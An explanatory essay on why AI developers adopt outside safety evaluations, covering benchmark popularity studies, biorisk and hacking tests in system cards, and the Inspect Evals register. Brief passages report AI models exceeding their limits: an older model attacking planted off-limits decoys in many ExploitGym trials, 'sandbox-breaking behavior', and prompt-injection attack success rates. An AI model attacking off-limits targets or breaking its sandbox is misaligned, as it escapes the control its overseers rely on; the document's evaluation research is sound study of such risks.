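# Why AI companies adopt external safety evaluations

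## What it means for a company to adopt an external evaluation

A safety evaluation, or "eval", tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave in a harmful way. One might measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, and another might measure how often it relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information to answer. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a standard score, so that anyone can use it to compare models. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, write their own evaluations, and so do universities, nonprofit groups and government bodies. An external evaluation is one written by people outside the company whose model it tests, no matter who runs it. Developers run a few external evaluations and ignore most. The people who write them, called eval authors, would like to know why, and the answer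 depends partly on what counts as adopting an evaluation.

### What an evaluation consists of

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, includes a small example with *Inspect*, its free software for building and running evaluations. The example adapts the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a person can work out that someone else holds a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for it. The dataset pairs each question with a target answer, here "pantry". The solver controls the steps between question and answer. It prompts the model to reason step by step, collects the reply and has the model criticise it. The scorer then compares the final reply with the target, in this case using a language model because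 replies tend to be wordy.

Many newer evaluations test agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines several terms for these evaluations. A task is a single problem with criteria for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the state of the real or simulated world when the trial ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, so a scorer that read only the agent's closing message could pass a model that had booked nothing. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools, records its answers and scores them.

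Readers often see only one number from an evaluation, and the same trials can yield very different ones. If a model succeeds at a task in 75% of trials, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in all of three trials and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding in at least one. Anthropic suggests the stricter figure for products whose users expect reliable behaviour. The more generous figure is probably more relevant for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can try again. Even the right figure means little on its own, so the UK institute's staff compare it with a baseline from human testers or other models, as *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes.

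The institute also uses methods that a developer cannot download as a dataset. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model by hand. In human uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. To adopt either method, a developer has to repeat the work itself or let the outsiders do it.

### Who chooses, runs and reads it

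An eval author who wants a developer to use a test deals with several groups. Researchers who train models run evaluations to see whether a change helped, while safety staff run them to look for danger. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job covered threat models, capability evaluations and risk thresholds, and that the work fed into release decisions. By August 2026, the company's research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, according to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes that article's central claim.

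An evaluation's author may persuade an engineer of its value, but other people approve releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The advisory group can also ask for further evaluation before it recommends a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar process, in which in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share the decision with the board and with a separate trust that has a governance role. These are the companies' own accounts of their procedures, and a company may adopt a particular test less formally.

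### Three ways to put an outside test to a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's staff download a public test and run it themselves. Outside researchers created both BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. A table of recent releases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists BBQ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and WMDP for xAI's Grok 4.1. A public test's creators need not take part, and they may learn that a developer has used their work only when the developer publishes a score.

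Some authors don't publish their tests, so a developer has to get a copy from them. They usually withhold a test because questions about biological or chemical weapons may contain dangerous information, or because published answers may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, a problem called contamination. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on a forum for the effective altruism community, suggests a compromise: share such tests privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random subset. The post is about developers' own tests, but outside authors face the same trade-off. Restricting a test protects it but makes it harder to adopt, because a developer has to know that it exists and whom to ask, and the authors have to decide whom to trust.

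The developer can also let an outside team run the test on its model, sometimes before release. The UK institute works this way, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has also done so. The outside team brings the tasks and usually the harness. It also does the elicitation, which is the prompting, tool-building and other work to get the model's best performance. The developer mainly provides access. This approach may allow a test to inform a developer's decisions even if no developer could install it, but it may not help a public test that is already well packaged.

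### Four depths of adoption

Adoption ranges from trying an evaluation once to using it regularly in decisions about release. At a minimum, someone inside the company runs the test once, looks at the score and takes no further action. Adoption is more extensive when staff run the test routinely, on each new model or each serious candidate. Anthropic describes how an in-house test of agents can "graduate" to routine use. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks, the test can join a suite that staff run continuously to catch any decline. A developer may also report the score publicly, in a release announcement or in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safety measures (some companies call it a model card).

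A company makes the deepest use of an external evaluation when it relies on the result in a release decision, so that a different score could have changed whether the model was released, when, or with what safeguards. Even then, it is hard to tell how much any one test affected the decision. For example, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, staff set performance levels in advance as warning signs and evaluate models against them. The company then weighs further evidence, which can include red teaming and resource-intensive evaluations by third parties, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement.

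In a hypothetical example, three university researchers publish GridBreak, an evaluation with 120 tasks in which a model tries to break into a power company's simulated network. An engineer at an AI company sees the paper, spends two days getting the code to work, and finds that the company's current model solves nine tasks. The company has now tried GridBreak once, but it won't run it again if the code fails with its next harness and nobody has time to repair it.

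Suppose instead that a colleague repairs GridBreak and the company runs it on every candidate model. The test is now in routine use, but outsiders don't know this because the staff who write the system card prefer a cyber test that competitors also report. A year later, they change their minds and publish that the new model solves 37 tasks, or 31%. The advisory group reads the score but doesn't act on it, because nobody agreed beforehand what score would be alarming, GridBreak has no human expert scores for comparison, and the company's own cyber tests already have thresholds. Maintenance was the first obstacle, followed by publicity and then interpretation. Tests don't have to reach these depths of adoption in order. A company can publish a score from a test it ran once, or base a decision on a result it never publishes.

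### The claim, and an early version of it

One explanation for why companies adopt some tests more than others focuses on what eval authors can change. On this view, adoption rises with discoverability (how likely the staff who choose tests are to come across an evaluation), ease of running, and hands-on support, meaning that the authors help a particular developer set up, run, check or interpret the test. Inspect Evals, a catalogue that accompanies the UK institute's software, is one practical example of this idea. Its register's stated aim is to make evaluations easier to submit, discover and run, and each entry points to a fixed version of the authors' code and gives the commands to run it. Rival explanations attribute adoption to the company's need for a test, its preference for tests it built itself, or its response to the law.

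In *Successful language model evals* (2024), Jason Wei, an AI researcher who had built two fairly popular benchmarks, calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers use it and the research community trusts it. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, quoted in Willison (2025), defines success by accuracy rather than use. By his standard, an evaluation succeeds if it ranks two systems as a skilled human judge would, even if nobody uses it.

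The tests Wei considered successful became popular through prominent papers. For the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, these were the papers on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning. For the MATH benchmark, it was the paper on a model called Minerva. The successful tests were also easy to run, unlike BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that Wei admired but found painful to use. He advised people who create tests to help others use them. He usually offered to run his own evaluations on other people's models, reasoning that if a model did well, its makers would like the test and promote it.

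Beyond these three conditions, Wei wanted a single headline number and at least 1,000 examples, so that scores would fluctuate less during training. He wanted very few errors in the answers or the grading, since a researcher who disagrees with a grade may stop using the test immediately. He warned against saturation, when leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them, and noted that hiding test questions limits contamination but makes the test harder to use. Adoption also depends on the company's priorities. Researchers run the tests their managers value, so Wei advised authors to win over managers. The topic also limits how much interest a benchmark can attract. One that Wei made from microscope images of diseased tissue drew 40 citations and no interest outside its speciality.

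Wei wrote from experience and offered no data. He looked for what successful tests had in common, but didn't count how many forgotten tests had the same advantages. His example of HELM, a Stanford project, is mixed evidence, since he praises it for running its tests on other people's models but thinks people used its first version less because it had too many metrics. He also wrote mainly about tests of capabilities such as maths, code and language understanding. A high maths score helps promote a model, which is why his offer to run a test could benefit everyone. A high score for helping to make a pathogen is more awkward to promote, although Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used mildly frightening results to their advantage too.

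### Why adoption is hard to observe

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people who worked on AI safety had believed that METR had a continuing arrangement to test leading models before release. If they could be wrong about a well-known evaluator, a university group that publishes a benchmark is unlikely to know which companies run it.

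*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no central record exists of which benchmarks people use. Its study of 31 safety benchmarks instead used citations and GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that users give to code on the site where most authors publish it. The two measures agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between citations per day and stars per day, where 1 would mean that both put the benchmarks in the same order. The choice of measure can change a finding. The benchmark papers drew significantly more stars than 382 other papers on the same safety topics, but showed no clear difference in citations.

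Citation counts and repository stars are both imperfect measures of whether companies use an evaluation. Citation counts can include papers that mention a benchmark only as background, and they omit engineers at developers who run it weekly without writing a paper. Starring a repository takes one click and doesn't show whether the user ever ran the code, let alone on an unreleased model. Restricted tests may have no public code to star.

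Release announcements at least come from the developers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks featured in announcements of 139 models from 2025. They think companies select these benchmarks for outside audiences and that the selection is unlikely to match what companies run internally. They excluded model cards because they were studying how companies advertise. Safety tests are therefore likely to be scarce in this data, regardless of what companies do in private. Counting how many releases feature a benchmark is also misleading, because some companies release far more models than others. Baack and colleagues correct for this by using the geometric mean √(companies × releases). A benchmark that one company features in 36 releases scores 6, while one that nine companies feature in a total of 16 releases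 scores 12.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a benchmark as important evidence of capability if it appears in at least two of five recent release reports. It assumes that the developers chose the benchmark independently. This is a sensible way to decide which benchmarks to audit, but a weaker measure of adoption, since a company may report a test simply because its rivals do.

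System cards come closest to showing the safety process, but they are also selective. Leicht lists the choice of what to feature in them among the ways developers amplify particular findings. Developers also record safety work in other documents. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or other reporting. Anthropic issues separate risk reports and may redact details about organisations it works with, so an outside tester's name could be missing. If an external test appears in a system card, someone ran it at least once and the developer was willing to publish the result. If it doesn't appear, the developer may be unaware of it, may have tried and abandoned it, or may run it every week without reporting it there.

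## How widely companies use outside evaluations

When eleven leading developers announced new models in 2025, they mentioned 231 benchmarks between them. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues compiled the list by hand from the announcements of 139 models, 112 of which mentioned at least one benchmark. Seven of the developers are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

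A few tests did spread widely. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were nearly as common. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in only 16.0%.

These figures can't show what share of all published evaluations companies adopt, because the dataset includes a benchmark only if at least one company highlighted it. For each of the 231 benchmarks, someone at a developer already knew about the test and had a score to report. Lack of awareness is probably not the main reason that only one company highlighted most of them, since staff at OpenAI can easily learn about a test once Google has put it in an announcement. They may have run the test and disliked the score, or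 they may prefer a test on which they have older results for comparison.

Companies may also be reluctant to advertise with a rival's test. Developers wrote or helped write 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and ten of these were OpenAI's. The other 195 came entirely from outside the companies that featured them, so external evaluations are the norm for the abilities that companies like to advertise.

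### What companies want from a score

The dataset covers advertising, nearly all of it about capabilities. None of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. Companies usually report results on those topics in system cards, which the study excludes. Its figures are therefore good evidence of how capability tests spread, but they provide almost no evidence about safety tests.

Several of the study's findings suggest that companies choose tests whose scores support the message they want to send. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A test's appeal also varies with the product and the audience. LiveCodeBench ranked first among models whose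 weights anyone can download and fourteenth among closed ones. MMMU, whose college-level questions include images, ranked second with Western developers and thirtieth with Chinese ones.

GPQA Diamond's popularity has little to do with its original purpose, which was safety research. The benchmark was designed to study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers even experts struggle to check, so it needed questions that a non-expert couldn't answer with a web search. Companies now feature the score in announcements to show how capable their models are.

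Baack and colleagues argue that developers favour tests that hint at artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level at which AI could do most human work. Nearly three quarters of the announcements featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, explicitly aim to track progress towards systems that match the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. A high score on such a test implies that the model could replace paid labour, which is a useful impression for a company to give. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the wording of announcements and benchmark papers. Other motives would produce the same pattern, since engineers may report MMLU-Pro simply because everyone else does.

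### How fast a new test spreads

Companies can start citing new benchmarks in their announcements quickly. Of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025, 28.1% had come out that year and another 31.6% in 2024. The newest benchmarks were most common in areas where models had only recently become useful. All twelve benchmarks for strategic planning by agents dated from 2025, as did seven of the thirteen for coordinating several tools, but only eight of the 51 for mathematics. Companies may therefore highlight a benchmark that matches their newest product sooner than a better mathematics benchmark.

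Baack and colleagues count SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software faults, as the most widely adopted benchmark published in 2025. OpenAI released it in August 2024. Correcting the date barely changes the percentages, but it removes the study's leading example of rapid uptake. The runner-up, Humanity's Last Exam, is a better example. This collection of very difficult academic questions came out in early 2025 and ranked ninth overall and sixth among closed models by the end of the year.

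The people who write popular benchmarks increasingly work for companies. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, they were 64.5% and 27.9%. Government staff made up less than half a percent of authors in all three groups. The study counts people, so a test with hundreds of authors affects these shares far more than a test with three. Industry authors also may not work for the developer that uses their test.

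Still, developers seem to be writing more of their own benchmarks. Of the 36 that they wrote or helped write and then used on their own models, more than half dated from 2025. Industry authors may have an advantage in getting their tests adopted because they know the staff who choose tests, or because they have engineers who can make a test easy to run, but we can't tell which from affiliations alone.

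### An exam that survived its critics

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in release announcements came after FutureHouse published this estimate. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity with developers. They note that MMLU, an older test of general knowledge with known errors in its answers, also remained among the ten most popular benchmarks.

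The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. The exam came out early in the year and the review in July, so around half of the mentions would have come after the review even if companies had mentioned the exam at a steady rate. New tests also take time to catch on, which would shift mentions later in the year. The review clearly didn't stop companies from using the exam, but some may have used it less than they otherwise would have.

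The critique also covered only the chemistry, biology and medicine questions, which make up about 18% of the exam, so the disputed answers are probably about 5% of the total. A company that reports one overall score might reasonably accept that, but anyone who used only the biology questions could not. Companies have kept using the exam. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, still includes it.

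Wei warns that researchers may abandon a test over a disputed grade. This warning probably applies best to a new benchmark that nobody depends on yet. Once several rivals report scores on the same test, a company that drops it has to explain why its score is missing.

### Outside tests of biological risk

System cards are the better record of safety tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, compared what eight developers had published about testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic reported ten such evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta had done less. Ho and Berg knew of nothing published on the subject by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although xAI has since reported one of the common tests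 for Grok 4.1.

Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages don't measure the share of outside tests, because the review uses "benchmark" for any set of closed-ended questions that software can grade automatically, whoever wrote them. OpenAI's benchmarks, for example, included an unpublished test of laboratory troubleshooting. With four or ten evaluations per company, a single test can also change the percentages a lot. Google DeepMind had the highest percentage but a less extensive set of tests overall. A company with few tests of its own may use public ones simply because they are available.

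The three public benchmarks that came up most often were the Virology Capabilities Test, written mainly by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio; parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench; and parts of WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for weapons knowledge. Ho and Berg found the virology test by far the most informative, because the other two were built for other purposes. FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a good research assistant. In one part, models look for errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP was meant to provide material for research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz.

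Companies were also still reporting results on LAB-Bench and WMDP, although leading models had largely saturated both benchmarks by June 2025. A low score on these tests is reassuring, since a model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out most of the practical difficulty. Once every new model scores high, the tests no longer provide that reassurance. Companies may have kept running them because both were public and easy to grade.

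Companies that report scores on the same benchmark may have run it differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a list of details that a report on a chemical or biological test should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the LAB-Bench protocol questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any evaluation, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23. With so many details missing, readers often can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of how each company ran the test.

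### Outside tests in recent system cards

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was using only one of those three benchmarks, the virology test, to reach its judgement on chemical and biological weapons for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of its September model. Every automated test it lists for that judgement had an outside author or partner. SecureBio contributed to all the ones for known weapons. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on the two for novel weapons and supplied results from 57 human participants for one of them.

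The same list includes a test that used no dataset. Frontier Design Group ran an exercise with Anthropic that paired five biologists with language-model experts and gave them 16 hours to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The exercise tested whether generalists with the model's help could match specialists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

For everyday harms, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies more on the company's own data. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests from difficult production conversations and its test of factual errors from answers that users had flagged as wrong, records that outsiders don't have. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent, OpenAI used a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a specialist company. The estimated chance that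 at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model.

Other organisations tested Astra too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in the security of AI models, describes three sets of hacking tests it worked on with OpenAI. The largest improvement came on FrontierCyber, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account of the release by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists two more testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

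The table lists outside evaluations of these two models. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house, so the table lists Anthropic as the tester for automated tests where it names no outside tester.

| Model | Outside evaluation | Who wrote it | Who ran it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Anthropic | Anthropic |
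| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, with Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Evading the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | RNA design and prediction of virus-shell function | Dyno Therapeutics, with Anthropic | Anthropic, with Dyno | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crop-disease exercise | Frontier Design Group, with Anthropic | Frontier Design Group, with Anthropic | Anthropic |
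| Claude Mythos 5.1 | BBQ (social bias) | Academic researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ExploitGym (hacking) | Academic researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Tests of AI research ability | METR | METR | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt-injection benchmark | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym with decoys | Academic researchers, adapted by OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
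| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and Atomic Challenges | Irregular | Irregular, with OpenAI | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests of behaviour outside the assigned task | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | Futurum Group |

Most of these evaluations come from organisations that test models for a living or have worked directly with the developer. Only BBQ and ExploitGym came from academic researchers whose work the companies could adopt on their own. The existence of a partnership doesn't show who approached whom, so this pattern is consistent both with hands-on support driving adoption and with companies first deciding they needed a virology or hacking test, then hiring or inviting a specialist to provide it.

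Some outside evaluators have worked with the same company on more than one model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), METR, Frontier Design Group and the UK institute tested Anthropic's next model before its release in November. Companies also use a few of the same tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results on ExploitGym, and Anthropic has also used a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

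Companies can use the same test for different purposes. Anthropic uses ExploitGym to measure how well a model can break into software, while OpenAI adapted it to measure whether a model leaves off-limits targets alone. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted decoys in the surrounding test software. It did this after an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems had played a central part. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of trials, while Astra never did. A count of companies using ExploitGym would include both companies but miss the difference in purpose.

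A count based on a single card can also mislead. Anthropic presented CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym as new additions in its card for Claude Opus 5. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on ExploitGym but none on CyScenarioBench, so someone who read only that card would conclude that Anthropic didn't use CyScenarioBench. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it was back by November. Credits can also change after a card is published. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and amended it two days later to note the Center for AI Safety's contribution to the virology test.

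Slightly lower scores on outside tests would probably not have changed how Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, judging by the September card. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and more than twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic took these results as support for the view that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. But it had already treated earlier models as having that ability and had applied the matching safeguards. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the November model, asking what higher number would have pushed it over the next threshold.

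### Why staff choose one test over another

Developers sometimes explain why they stop using a test. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's DNA-screening evaluation from future cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designed DNA would work biologically. The grading can reject valid designs and pass ones that would never produce a functioning virus. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. These are good reasons to drop a test, but they don't explain why Anthropic included SecureBio's evaluation in the first place and not others.

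Researchers do not appear to have published a study asking developers' staff why they chose one outside evaluation over another. The nearest evidence comes from a few interviews about how companies test models in-house. Researchers would also need to ask about the evaluations that companies didn't adopt, including those an engineer tried for an afternoon and gave up on, because these don't appear in announcements or system cards.

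## How companies find an evaluation

Evaluation authors usually announce a new evaluation in a paper and put the code and data online. An AI company's staff may then learn about it from a catalogue, a public leaderboard, a rival's release report or someone they know. Researchers have measured how much attention evaluations get from other researchers, but there is very little data on which of these routes leads a company to run one.

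### Papers and code

Chu and colleagues count more than 250,000 papers on large language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 50,000 of them about safety. A company's safety team can read only a small fraction of these.

The main AI conferences publish papers five or six months after the submission deadline, as Baack and colleagues note, so many authors first post a preprint, a version that hasn't been peer reviewed. Companies don't seem to wait for the conference, since many of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025 had come out that same year.

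Acceptance at a good conference might still make a test look more trustworthy. Chu and colleagues compared citations per day for safety benchmarks published at leading conferences, at other conferences, and only as preprints or workshop papers. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but with 31 papers in three groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The team also recorded each paper's publication status in November 2024, when the newest papers had had little time to get through review. Of the 42 researchers who answered the team's survey, 17 thought the venue affects a paper's influence and 21 thought it doesn't.

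Chu and colleagues found accessible code repositories for 87% of safety benchmark papers, against 44% of other papers on the same topics, so having code online doesn't make a benchmark stand out. Code also seems to get little notice until a paper accompanies it. For 12 of the benchmarks, the code came out before the paper, and in 11 of those cases the number of GitHub stars jumped when the paper appeared. The exception was a paper with only one citation.

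Authors can tell from stars and citations that someone has noticed their work, but they may never learn which companies used a dataset they posted on Hugging Face.

### Well-known authors

Chu and colleagues found a much clearer link between who wrote a test and how often it was cited. They compared the highest h-index among each paper's authors (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each) with the paper's citations per day. The rank correlation was 0.71. With so few papers, a similar set could plausibly give anything from about 0.5 to 0.85, but even the low end is a substantial correlation. Having an author from industry made no detectable difference to citations (p = 0.834).

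One explanation is that well-known researchers get more attention. An engineer who sees three new benchmarks for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may open the one by the researcher she has heard of. Sociologists of science call this the Matthew effect.

Well-known researchers may also write better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues could not measure a benchmark's scientific quality. They found that prominent authors' code scored no better on standard quality checks, which makes better engineering a less likely reason for their benchmarks' spread, but code quality has little to do with whether the questions are well chosen. An experienced researcher may also pick a more important topic or publish on it first. Citations per day correct for a paper's age but not for the advantage of being first.

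Contacts are a third possibility, since senior researchers often have former students and collaborators at AI companies. The result for industry authors shows that even having a co-author at a company doesn't bring more citations, but a friend's recommendation inside a company may still lead to use that citations don't record.

A benchmark's popularity could also make its author more prominent, but this probably explains little of the 0.71 correlation, because a single paper can raise its author's h-index by at most one. This is a more serious problem for the study's other measure of prominence, an author's total citations, which includes citations to the benchmark itself. Total citations had a correlation of 0.58 with GitHub stars.

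Reputation probably helps a test get noticed, but the study can't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of quality and contacts. It also measures attention from researchers, who may choose tests differently than companies do.

The same study has a weaker result on web search. The team searched Google for evaluations on each safety topic and counted how often each benchmark paper appeared in the first 50 results. A regression in the appendix, which included seven other factors, found no significant link between how often a paper appeared and how often it was cited (p = 0.339). Chu and colleagues treat this as exploratory. They would have needed about 80 papers by the usual rule of thumb of ten observations per factor. Most of the researchers they surveyed (31 of 42) believe that search visibility affects a paper's influence, but the sample is too small to show whether they are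 right.

### The Inspect Evals Register

A catalogue saves staff from searching the literature. UK AISI's *Evals*, a page on the UK AI Security Institute's site for its Inspect software, lists tests by subject. Each entry gives the test's name, number of samples and a short description, usually with a link to the paper. A reader can compare dozens of coding tests in a few minutes but still has to check the details. For example, SWE-bench Pro appears twice, in versions from two different organisations, and the entry for Legacy-Bench covers only ten public sample tasks.

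Many of the tests on that page come from Inspect Evals. Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals* as a joint project of the UK institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, with a few dozen evaluations. At first it hosted the tests itself. Authors and volunteers submitted code, the maintainers reviewed it, and users installed everything as one package. By May 2026 the package held more than 120 evaluations.

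Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains why that arrangement became too hard to maintain. Tests in one package share the same supporting software, so setting the version that one test needs can break another. Users also wanted tests they could trust, but reviewing every submission thoroughly put contributors off and took more time than the maintainers had. In Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from September 2025, the maintainers expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering hours they needed to respond promptly to bug reports and submissions. They also said an update to Hugging Face's software had completely broken some evaluations.

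On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories, and the project lists them in a register.

To register GridBreak, the imaginary test of hacking a power company's network, its developers would first need a public GitHub repository. They would add a standard file so that others can install the code, declare that it depends on Inspect, mark each task in the way Inspect requires, and specify the exact version of any outside file it downloads. If they had written GridBreak for a different harness, they would have to convert it to Inspect first.

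Next, the authors would fill in a short file with the test's title, description and location. The file includes a pinned commit, a 40-character code that identifies one exact version of the repository. They could also add scores from models they had already tested. A script would then check the file and generate a web page from it, and the authors would submit the result for review.

Pinning means two companies that follow the same listing run the same code, even months apart. It also means that if a June update to GridBreak fixes a grading error, people who use the register keep getting the faulty version until someone updates the listing.

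Software then checks that the form is complete, the repository is public, the pinned version exists and no other entry has the same name. For a new test or an important change, Anthropic's model Claude also reviews the code. According to the Inspect Evals guide, Claude checks that each task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code doesn't steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run a model's code without isolating it from the user's machine. A human maintainer can overrule Claude but not the automatic checks.

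GridBreak's page then shows users the description, any scores the authors supplied, a link to their repository, and the commands to download, install and run the pinned version.

These checks catch broken links and dangerous code, but not bad tests. GridBreak could have wrong answers for a third of its tasks and still be listed. The project has standards for validity and scoring, but listed tests don't have to meet them. The team plans to show how well each test meets such standards, so that users can decide for themselves.

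The new register may be fairer to unknown authors. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known evaluation organisations, and generally rules out individuals' tests that nobody else has published or adopted. A catalogue of tests chosen this way mostly helps people find tests that are already easy to find. Tests don't have to meet the guide's preferences to join the register, so a little-known author can now get a listing, although it may be one of hundreds.

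It is less clear who runs the project today. Arcadia Impact managed it from January 2025 under a contract with the UK institute. Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, confirmed this in a later forum comment but added that a restructuring was under way. The guides published since the move to a register don't name a current operator. They mention Generality Labs, but only as the maintainer of a template for writing new tests.

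There is good evidence that government testers use Inspect Evals. In its appeal, Arcadia Impact lists the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluator METR and the research organisation RAND as users, but no AI developers. When the maintainers asked for feedback, six people at the UK institute and two at CAISI sent detailed replies. Developers may still use the catalogue, since anyone can download the code without telling the maintainers. Government testers may also introduce companies to a test when they evaluate new models. But nobody seems to have documented a company finding a safety test in the catalogue and then adopting it.

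### Leaderboards and dashboards

A leaderboard lets companies see how their models did on a test without running it themselves. Customers and journalists can see the ranking too, which gives companies a reason to care about the test. Whoever runs the leaderboard, often the test's author, has to test the models.

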